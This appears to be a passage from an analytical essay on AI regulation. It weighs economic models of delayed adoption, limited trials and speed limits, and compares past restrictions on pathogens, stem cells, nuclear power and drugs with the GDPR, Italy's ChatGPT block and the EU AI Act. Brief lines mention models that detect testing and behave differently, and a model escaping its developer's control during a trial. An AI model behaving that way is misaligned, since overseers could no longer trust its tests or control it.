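| 0.2 | 0 (the laboratory is too weak to justify adopting later) | Adopt at once (0.43) | Never adopt (0) |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | Adopt at once (0.43) | Wait (0.23) |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | Wait (0.47) | Wait (0.47) |

In this model, λ is a country's capacity to find a danger before the technology is in wide use. If λ is 0.8, a rule that delays a reversible technology so that research can catch up is slightly better than free use. But if the rule also drives away enough researchers to reduce λ to 0.5, waiting is worth only about half as much, and the country would have done better without the rule. The chance that a harmful technology gets past the laboratory and into use also rises, from 6 percent to 15 percent.

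If adoption is irreversible, however, waiting is still the best choice at λ = 0.5, although it is worth less than at 0.8. Even if the rule destroyed all research and λ fell to zero, never adopting would be better than adopting at an expected loss of 0.38. The country would give up a technology that is probably harmless, but would be in no more danger than under free use. The capacity argument is therefore strongest for uses of AI that people can easily stop, such as a chatbot on a company's own servers. It is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

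For a pessimistic planner, the general conditions are:

- Waiting beats adopting at once, when adoption is reversible, if λ > 1 − (µd − b)/(δµ(d − b)).
- Waiting beats never adopting if λ > (µd − b)/(µ(d − b)).

The thresholds are sensitive to µ, and at µ = 0.35 they move to about 0.58 and 0.38. An optimistic planner would adopt a reversible technology at once, however good the laboratory was, because early use would be worthwhile even without learning.

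They also depend on Gans's assumption that a single period of full use reveals any harm with certainty. This assumption favors learning by doing, because some harms take years to appear and others are hard to trace to AI. If full use reveals a real harm only half the time, adopting at once is worth 0.025, and waiting is better once λ is above about 0.25. With the example's other numbers unchanged, waiting can still be better when a laboratory is up to about 25 percentage points less likely than full use to detect a real harm.

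Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 conference draft do not follow from its payoffs, so it is safer to work from the payoffs when trying other numbers. The draft gives (1 + δ)b/(d − δb) as the highest µ at which reversible adoption is worthwhile. But the payoff from adopting at once is b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b, which is zero when µ = (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). In the example, the limit is 0.61 under the draft's formula and 0.39 under the corrected one. A planner who used the draft's formula would adopt at µ = 0.5 and expect to lose 0.55.

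The formula for irreversible adoption has a similar problem. When a partial start is best, its scale should be [b − µd + δµ(d − b)]/[2δµ(d − b)], but the draft has b(1 − δµ) in place of δµ(d − b) in the numerator. The draft also gives 0.33 as the highest µ at which some early use is worthwhile in its example, but the limit implied by the payoffs is about 0.29. At µ = 0.3, the draft's result is to start at about a third of full use, when the right choice is not to start. Correcting these errors doesn't change Gans's general conclusions. Gans (2025) may have made the corrections in the version published in the journal *Economic Policy*.

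### A trial before full release

A real regulator has to deal with companies that may disagree with it about how dangerous their products are. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying in an interview that the only proper way to address AI's risks was to release products and learn. In the model, people do learn from use, but a limited number of users may be enough.

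A developer can release an algorithm to everyone or try it first on a limited group. A trial with n users has a (n/κ)^α chance of producing information, where κ is the number of users that guarantees information and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with 1 percent of κ users has a 10 percent chance of producing information, and one with 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. The first few users therefore add the most to the chance of learning something. When full release looks too risky, a trial of some size is always worthwhile if the developer can withdraw the algorithm afterwards and the trial has no fixed cost.

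Developers in the model run larger trials than society would want and sometimes release algorithms that do more harm than good. They bear only a small part of the harm to others, and they are more optimistic than the regulator about how large it will be.

The usual economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, a tax on actual damage works perfectly. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it releases too readily. The regulator could instead tax the damage it expects, with a correction for the developer's optimism, but it cannot observe what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

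Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule avoids this problem. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the algorithm to everyone or only to a trial group of limited size. After the trial, the regulator decides whether the developer may release it widely or must withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the same limit applies to every developer.

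Regulators have supervised limited trials before. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator began letting companies test new products on a small number of customers, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. Unlike these schemes, which only allow trials, the rule in the model can require them. Guerreiro and colleagues think the EU's AI Act, which provides for trials and bans some high-risk uses, is closer to their rule than the American reliance on lawsuits after harm occurs.

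A compulsory trial that delays release is heavy regulation, and in this model it improves on free release because it exposes fewer people to harm. But it lowers the chance of learning, since fewer people use the algorithm than under full release. The result supports the case for restriction, though it also supports the capacity side's point that a limit on use can reduce what people learn.

The rule also depends on a competent regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues measure the benefit to society using the regulator's own beliefs about risk, so a regulator whose beliefs are badly wrong would still count as choosing the best policy. They also assume that everyone can see what a successful trial reveals. In practice, someone has to design the trial and interpret the results, and a country that has lost its experts may do this badly.

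They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. A trial has no value in that case, so the regulator allows or forbids each algorithm based on what it already knows. This assumption removes the future benefits as well as the chance to withdraw, so it is harsher than Gans's version, where waiting for a laboratory can still be worthwhile.

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a company doing this. The comparison is reasonable, but Anthropic chose who took part in Glasswing, whereas the model assumes that users are interchangeable and that everyone sees the result.

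### A limit on speed

Gans models learning by doing and laboratory learning separately, but both can happen at once. Suppose that in the worked example adoption is irreversible, λ is 0.3, and users and the laboratory discover harm independently. Waiting is then worth 0.063, while allowing 11 percent of full use as the laboratory works is worth 0.070. A small start is therefore slightly better than none, although its value would be negative without the laboratory.

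Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this combination more generally in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale back down. *Scale* can mean how widely people use the technology or how far the company has developed it, so the model also applies to limits on training. The company learns both as it scales up and as time passes. Unlike the calculation above, the model allows these two sources of information to depend on each other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been at a large scale for several years.

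In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it bears less of the harm or because it gains more from success. The company also knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator does not know how much more the company knows or how willing it is to gamble. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

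The answer is an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would scale up if it were in charge and had only the information it has now, and revises the cap as it learns more. The company may go more slowly.

No rule can offer a better guarantee than the cap. In one possible case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so the regulator can do no better than choose the speed itself, which the cap achieves. The harder part of the proof shows that the result is never worse than this. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, it may have seen bad news or want to keep its options open until more evidence arrives. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any slowdown it finds worthwhile also benefits society.

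Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when a technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule among those with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a company might ignore a strict rule if it expected the government to relax the rule once the technology was in place.

A speed limit can also allow time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for this by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, for example because researchers find a remedy or governments build new institutions. Their results still hold, even if the remedy comes more slowly when the technology is already at a large scale. This extension is the closest any of the four models comes to the argument that restriction lets research catch up.

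The guarantee depends on how well informed the regulator is. With poor information, even the best available rule may let a dangerous technology grow or hold back a safe one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also do not think the case for a speed limit settles when to impose one. In June 2026, they judged the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

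### What the models leave out

All four models describe a single society, so none includes a rival country that ignores the restriction. Gans points out that a country can learn from use elsewhere, which tempts each country to leave the experiments to others. Learning from abroad can make waiting more attractive. If use abroad revealed every harm, λ in the worked example would in effect be 1, and waiting would be worth 0.63, compared with 0.43 for adopting at once. But the country would need researchers able to study what happened abroad, and if every country waited, none would learn this way. Waiting also cannot protect people from foreign AI that harms them across borders, such as a tool for cyberattacks. Guerreiro and colleagues call international cooperation essential for such harms.

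The models are also poorly suited to catastrophes. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a society can survive and respond to. In the worked example, adopting a reversible technology immediately is worthwhile only if the damage is no more than about 5.4 times the benefit. If the chance of harm were only 1 percent, the limit would be about 189 times. A disaster that killed a large part of the population could exceed either limit. It might also leave nobody able to withdraw the technology, in which case adoption would not be reversible.

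Small trials can also be dangerous when the harm doesn't depend on the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, so in their model a small enough trial is always fairly safe. That assumption may hold for a product that spreads misinformation, but it would not hold for a model that could help a single user make a biological weapon, or for one that escaped its developer's control during the trial.

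Finally, the economic models assume that the rate of laboratory learning, λ, doesn't depend on which rule the government adopts, but the capacity argument is that it does. A limit on release that still let researchers examine an AI model might hardly affect λ, and a rule that made developers pay for independent tests might raise it. A ban on training would lower λ for any danger that appears only in AI models nobody has yet made, and a rule that drove researchers abroad would lower it more generally.

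In the worked example, λ starts at 0.8. If adoption is reversible, a fall of 0.05 is enough to make waiting worse than free use. If adoption is irreversible, λ can fall by almost 0.58 before waiting stops being worthwhile.

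## What restrictions on research did in other fields

Other fields offer some evidence on whether a restriction changes λ, the chance that research detects a real harm. Governments have restricted work with dangerous pathogens, research on human embryonic stem cells, nuclear power and the sale of new drugs, and at least some record exists of what happened to knowledge after each restriction. None of these restrictions was a controlled experiment, and the evidence on nuclear power is much thinner than the rest.

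### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that no law kept him from owning them, and that he pleaded guilty to wire fraud because he had faked a laboratory's letterhead. Congress responded by requiring laboratories to register if they shipped or received certain organisms and toxins, known as *select agents*, but not if they only kept them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax made 22 people ill and killed five of them. The FBI then asked which laboratories held anthrax, and the government probably could not give it a complete list.

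Two stricter laws followed, which restricted study of select agents directly. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred some groups, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing the agents, and set a prison term of up to ten years for possession without a peaceful purpose. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required everyone who held the agents to register, submit staff for security checks and accept inspections. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

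Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. They found that output had not fallen. The number of papers rose, new authors entered the field and more institutions worked together. But each paper cost much more, as the figures that Morse quotes from the study show:

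| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | Papers per million dollars after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But research on the control organism also became more expensive. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola research would have risen by the same factor as the control's without the laws, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

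Morse argues that the rules can't explain all of even this remainder, because the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing, and experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive. Morse works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules, but the objection is sound. Funding also grew greatly after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase in money can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, since new laboratories take years to publish anything. The rise in output doesn't show that the laws were harmless either, because the extra money might have produced many more papers without them.

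Researchers' accounts make it plausible that the rules caused part of the increase. The army virologist Lisa Hensley recalls in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that in 1998 she needed about a month to get cleared for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months to enter even the next level down, where they trained, though some of the delay came from the army's own rules. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

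The effect on collaboration with foreign scientists is less clear. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that the laws had inhibited it. But according to the published paper, joint authorship with foreign scientists grew for Ebola and shrank only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. It is odd that rules about possessing dangerous organisms would have had their greatest effect on research that didn't use them.

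Some losses would hardly show up in a count of papers. Valley fever is a lung disease that affects 50,000 people a year, and the fungus that causes it was once a select agent. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* reports that some laboratories stopped sending patient samples to John Galgiani, a researcher in Arizona, and began destroying them because the new rules were so burdensome. The fungus lives in desert soil, where a terrorist could also look for it. Morse accepts that the rules may be of limited benefit for organisms that people can isolate from nature, but notes that nobody knows how many collections were destroyed because of the rules and how many would have closed anyway for lack of money.

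Under the laws, the government also learned who held which organisms, and laboratories had to report accidents. Between 2004 and 2010 they filed 727 reports, of which 639 concerned releases, 88 losses and none theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in transit among 3,412 transfers.

### Human embryonic stem cells

Research on the stem cell restrictions has a better design. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. A line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and starting one meant destroying an embryo. Scientists could still work on new lines with private, state or local money.

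The government made its first grants for this research under the policy. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, nevertheless treat it as a restriction, because scientists had come to expect a more generous policy under President Clinton. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the old lines, which made them of little use for treating people.

To measure the effect, they took the papers that founded the field between 1998 and 2000 and counted how often later papers cited them. Anyone building on the early discoveries would almost have to cite at least one of these papers. They then did the same for the founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists discovered it at about the same time, and the policy did not affect it. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was probably responsible.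 The comparison removes influences common to both fields, such as the growth of science in Asia or the disruption after September 11.

American researchers published 35 to 40 percent fewer stem cell papers than expected from the comparison. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007.

Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, while those at other universities did not. Papers with foreign co-authors were also less affected than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues attribute this to money and contacts. Harvard and other leading universities raised funds from private donors, and several received pledges of more than $10 million. Private funding seems to have roughly equalled public funding. A researcher who wanted to use both had to run two physically separate laboratories, which a rich university could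 afford more easily. State money cannot explain how the recovery began, because the first state to pay for research projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

Others went abroad for help. Britain, Israel, Sweden and Singapore allowed research on new lines, though few laboratories anywhere had the skill to grow them.

The study has weaknesses, several of which Furman and colleagues point out. Citations are a noisy measure of knowledge, and the method misses any research that started from a discovery made after 2001. It also measures American work relative to foreign work, so part of the gap may reflect foreign gains. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for the field, although there was no large coordinated change of policy abroad at the time. The estimate also depends on the assumption that, without the restrictions, American stem cell research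 would have kept pace with foreign research, as American research on RNA interference did.

Still, this is the clearest evidence that a fairly mild restriction can reduce research. The loss was temporary for those with other funding. A ban on the research itself would have cut off private funding too, and the study can't show how many scientists would then have left the field or the country.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

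The German case is closest to the capacity argument, because the government gave up an industry and then worried about losing its expertise. Germany had decided to stop producing nuclear electricity by the end of 2022. In 2020 the federal government sent parliament a plan for preserving expertise in nuclear safety (Bundesregierung, 2020).

The plan gives several reasons why a country without nuclear power still needs nuclear experts. Germany has to dismantle its old plants safely and store their waste, which will take far longer than the exit itself. Neighbouring countries will keep running reactors and build new ones, some to unfamiliar designs, and an accident there could harm people in Germany. The government wanted to judge those risks for itself and influence foreign safety standards. The coalition parties had already argued in their agreement that anyone who wants a say in safety questions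 must have the necessary competence.

Germany was already short of skilled workers in 2020. The federal government did not expect the power companies to solve the problem, because a company that has shut down and dismantled its plants has no reason to keep people who know how to run them. The plan therefore proposes better records and ways to pass on "know-why", its term for the experience behind the procedures, for example by letting new employees overlap with the people they are replacing.

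The plan makes 32 recommendations, covering university teaching, further training, research, knowledge networks, international work and careers. In some of them, a government committed to ending nuclear power at home accepted much of the argument that a country needs its own industry and equipment. The plan supports German research facilities partly because relying on foreign ones would mean accepting other people's timetables and having less influence over what is studied. It also recommends avoiding trade barriers for German nuclear suppliers, since companies that work on foreign plants bring back information about them.

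Ministries were to carry out the plan within their existing budgets, and many of its recommendations concerned universities and other bodies that the federal government does not control. The plan included a commitment to review the results within five years.

Little is known about those results. KVKT (2025), a network of German nuclear research institutions, warned that Germany would permanently lose its expertise without lasting support for research. KernD, the nuclear industry's association, welcomed the plan but says universities can no longer be sure of training enough specialists in the medium term. It reports that some subjects, including neutronics (the study of how neutrons behave in a reactor), already lack professors. Both organisations would benefit from more funding, and neither warning measures how well Germany can assess a foreign reactor today.

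The German evidence also lacks a comparison group. A good study would track the number of nuclear safety specialists in Germany and in a similar country that kept its reactors, starting before Germany decided to give up nuclear power. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the shortage the exit caused, since young people may have been avoiding the subject anyway. The German case does show that a government can foresee the loss of expertise and plan for it, and that people in the field still considered the problem unsolved five years later.

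### Proof that drugs work

The 1962 American drug law is evidence for the opposite view. Before it, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency raised no objection within a set time, the company could sell the drug. Then doctors in other countries discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An FDA reviewer had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, but the scandal created enough support in Congress to pass a stricter one.

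The new law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug was effective, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. This usually meant controlled trials, in which some patients receive the drug and similar patients receive a placebo or another treatment. The requirement restricted sales, but it also indirectly increased funding for research, because companies had to finance the trials if they wanted to sell a drug. The law placed some limits on research too, since companies now had to submit the results of earlier tests before trying a drug on people.

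The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938, and the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence for them. By 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about three in ten, as not effective. This meant that nobody had produced good evidence that they worked, though a few may have. Doctors had prescribed many of these products for years without finding out whether they worked. Patients often recover on their own, so doctors learn little about a drug's effect unless someone compares patients who took it with patients who did not.

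The law deserves only part of the credit for this, because controlled trials were already spreading. British researchers had run a famous trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in the 1940s. The law made controlled trials a condition of doing business, which probably brought them into general use faster than persuasion would have.

Critics argued that the law's harms outweighed its benefits. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He used earlier trends to estimate how many would have been introduced without the law, and concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Others spoke of a "drug lag", because some medicines reached patients in Britain years earlier than in the United States.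 People who die because a drug they needed was not approved are harder to identify than people harmed by an approved drug.

Peltzman's comparison is weak because the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to allow for this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American fall would have matched Britain's without the 1962 law, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. Britain tightened its own safety checks in those years, so the true effect may have been larger.

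Practolol, one of the drugs in the dispute, complicates the argument for both sides. British doctors could prescribe this heart medicine from 1970, while Americans went without it, and critics counted its absence among the harms of the lag. By the mid-1970s, doctors had found that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use. American caution had spared patients there, but the trials had missed the harm, and doctors discovered it only because many people were taking the drug.

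### What made the difference

| Case | What the rule restricted | Who paid for research afterwards | Work with foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Possession, and therefore study | The federal government, which spent much more | Legal but slower |
| Stem cells | Federal funding for work on new cell lines | Private donors and companies, some federal and later state money | Legal, and it softened the loss |
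| Nuclear power | Commercial electricity production | The federal government, within existing budgets | Legal, and central to the plan |
| Drugs | Sale without proof of effect | Companies that wanted approval | Legal, and companies could launch drugs abroad first |

Money seems to have mattered at least as much as the wording of the rule. Anthrax research grew under strict controls because Congress paid for it, and stem cell research recovered where universities found other funds. The drug law made companies pay. Germany closed its industry without promising any extra money for the expertise it wanted to keep. Warnings of lost expertise have been most persistent there, but they are also the weakest evidence from the four cases.

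The effects also depended on what was restricted. Rules on possession and research funding made knowledge harder to gain or reduced the amount of it, at least for a while. The rule on selling drugs increased what people knew about each drug but probably reduced the number of drugs. A limit on releasing AI models would involve roughly the same tradeoff, provided the limit depended on evidence. A plain ban on sale would have given drug companies no reason to run trials.

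All four cases left researchers free to work with foreigners, so none of them shows what happens to a country that cuts itself off.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference is that a few companies do most frontier AI research, whereas stem cell and pathogen research took place largely in universities and government laboratories. A university that lost federal support for stem cell research could replace it with a gift of some tens of millions of dollars, which is how the American field recovered. Frontier AI research mostly could not recover this way, because few donors could pay for the computing power to train a frontier model, and a legal limit on training would also apply to privately funded models.

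Academics would still have existing models to study, much as stem cell researchers still had the old cell lines. That comparison is only partly encouraging, because scientists wanted new lines since the old ones were unsuitable for treating people.

Companies also publish selectively. Dias et al. and Furman et al. could measure knowledge by counting papers because academic scientists publish what they find. The same method would miss a great deal in AI. A restriction might lead a company to stop its safety research without any drop in publications, and a company might learn a lot during a pause without publishing any of it.

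The concentration of AI research in a few large companies makes regulation cheaper in one respect. The pathogen rules applied to hundreds of facilities, each with its own locks, inventories and paperwork, whereas a large AI company can spread the cost of compliance over far more research. But if one such company stopped work or moved away, the country could lose a large share of its AI experts at once. The nearest parallel is Germany, where a handful of power companies held most of the knowledge of how to run a reactor and had no reason to preserve it after the country gave up nuclear power.

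The drug law is the closest match to the structure of the AI industry. Drug companies also owned the product and most of the data, and the government made them produce evidence before they could sell it. The evidence itself is less comparable. By 1962 doctors and statisticians largely agreed on what a good trial looked like, but researchers have no equally trusted way to show that a frontier model is safe. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, a problem that drugs don't pose. A law that demanded proof nobody knew how to supply would amount to a ban, or would favour the companies with the most convincing paperwork. Whether testing requirements for AI can avoid this depends on how governments write them.

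A delay of the same length would probably harm AI research more than it harmed stem cell research. American stem cell research lagged for about three years and then recovered, and the cells had not changed in the meantime. Frontier models change greatly in three years, so researchers who fell behind for that long might be studying systems that few people still used, unless the restriction also slowed model development everywhere.

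Another parallel with pathogen research favours restriction. According to Morse, the anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, which would mean that research meant to protect people supplied the weapon. Karnofsky similarly worried that a dangerous model's weights could be stolen. Where research creates the danger, a rule could be worth having even if it makes research several times more expensive, but its supporters would need to show that it prevents thefts or accidents. The American record is not enough to show this. Laboratories reported no thefts under the new rules, but that cannot be reliably compared with the earlier period, when not all of them had to report which pathogens they held.

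## Whether regulation shrinks a country's AI industry

The capacity argument starts from the claim that heavy rules shrink a country's AI research and industry. American stem cell research shrank for a few years after a restriction on public funding, but companies do most frontier AI research, and they may respond to rules differently than publicly funded labs do. The closest evidence on companies comes from the EU's data protection law and Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023. Economists have studied how these measures affected investment, apps and software, but none measured the effect on safety research.

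### The data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal information and lets authorities fine them up to 4 percent of their annual revenue. It raises the cost of products that depend on personal data, including many AI products, although it is not an AI law.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world between January 2014 and April 2019, so that anything that affected investors everywhere would cancel out. Monthly European deals fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones after the regulation took effect, according to a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The comparison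 with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall was about 31 percent for ventures that relied more heavily on data, and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

AI start-ups tend to be young and to need a lot of data, so this result supports the capacity argument. But the effect was largest in the first six months, and the data end less than a year after the law took effect. Some investors may have been waiting to see how the authorities would enforce it. A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors also became less likely to lead a group investing in a European venture or to be its only investor. Lead investors usually judge a company's prospects and organise the others, so Europe may have lost some expertise as well as money.

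The best-known estimate of the law's effect comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent.

Janßen and colleagues think the loss of new apps did more harm than the withdrawal of existing ones. A developer knows how many people use an existing app and will withdraw it only if it isn't worth the cost of compliance. But nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as sharply as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have kept out useful apps as well as useless ones.

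Unlike the venture capital study, the study by Janßen and colleagues has no proper comparison group. The GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so they could find few apps it didn't affect. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require developers to update old apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

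This objection is strong against the figure for withdrawn apps but weaker against the figure for new ones, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge had no effect. The fall in both stores could still have another cause, such as an already crowded market. In October 2019 Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers who were still in business. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Europe clearly lost some products because of the law, though probably fewer than a third of all apps.

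Regulation can also attract investment. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency companies covered by a new EU law with companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. They estimate that the law raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent. All of the measurable gain went to late-stage companies, perhaps because established businesses benefit most from a clear legal status, and none went to early-stage companies, which suffered most under the GDPR.

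### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Because the decision came suddenly and applied to one country, economists could compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries just before and after it. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

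Two economists at Monash University, Kreitmeir and Raschky, published the first estimate within weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian users with users in Austria and France, over 8,000 people in all, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure, which people still quote, measures only whether a user published a finished version of a program on a given day, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an organisation they belonged to. About 2.4 percent of these users did so on an ordinary day, and the block lowered the share by about 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error allows a fall of anywhere from 9 to 91 percent. These users' total activity on the site did not measurably change.

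A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares the four working days before the block with the four after it, and finds no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce anything in the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been giving beginners code they could not recognise as faulty, or distracting them. Experienced users closed fewer reported problems, but that result is only weakly significant. The paper counts users as less experienced if they opened their account in 2017 or later, which is a crude test of skill.

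*Beyond Code* (2025) also studies the block and finds a smaller fall than the first paper did.

| Study | Measure | Change in Italy after the block |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Chance of publishing a finished version, among users with an organisation | About 50 percent lower for two working days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Chance of any productive activity in a day | No significant overall change, and a brief rise of about 10 percent for less experienced users |
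| *Beyond Code* | Programmers' productivity | 8.7 percent lower immediately afterwards |

These results are too inconsistent to support a confident claim about productivity. They are also weak evidence about the effects of a general AI ban, because Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool.

The evidence that people evaded the block is more consistent. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day after the block began. Use of a harder-to-detect part of Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so evasion probably helped individuals more than organisations. That would matter for safety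 research, because universities and government agencies cannot easily base research on access that the law forbids.

### Studies of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 the EU postponed the law's heaviest duties, which cover uses of AI classed as high-risk, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Because these duties do not yet apply, researchers have mostly studied how companies reacted to the law's announcement.

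In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined medical devices that use AI. They used six years of data on approvals and patents, and also considered venture funding. They found no lasting, statistically significant change after the Act was announced, except that one source showed a difference in averages between EU and other countries. This counts against the idea that the proposal alone caused companies to leave, but it doesn't show what will happen once they have to comply. Medical devices were also already strictly regulated, so another law may matter less there than elsewhere.

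In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) counted applications to the European Patent Office for core AI techniques. Applications from the EU grew by 97.9 percent after the AI Act was proposed, compared with 78.6 percent for the United States and 102.3 percent for the rest of the world. They conclude that the law did not suppress innovation and, combined with public funding, encouraged it.

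The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The "after" period is the single year 2021, when the law was still a draft. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from that of the EU's heavy spending on research and chips. They also built an artificial comparison for the EU out of American, British, South Korean and Swiss figures, and the EU's share of AI patents was 3.8 percentage points above this comparison. But differences of that size were common when they ran the same test on countries without the law (p = 0.58). They stress that EU patents never fell in absolute terms after any of the laws they studied, but when a field is growing quickly everywhere, a country can keep growing and still fall far behind.

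Tomić and Dragičević also test whether Europe is losing its AI researchers. In 2022, American inventors contributed the equivalent of about 98 AI patents to European applicants, while European inventors contributed the equivalent of about 77 to American applicants. They take this as evidence against a brain drain. However, the records classify inventors by country of residence, so a German who moves to California and joins an American company is counted as an American inventor working for an American applicant. The comparison therefore misses researchers who emigrate. It would also count a European company's new laboratory in California as American talent flowing to Europe, even though the work had left Europe.

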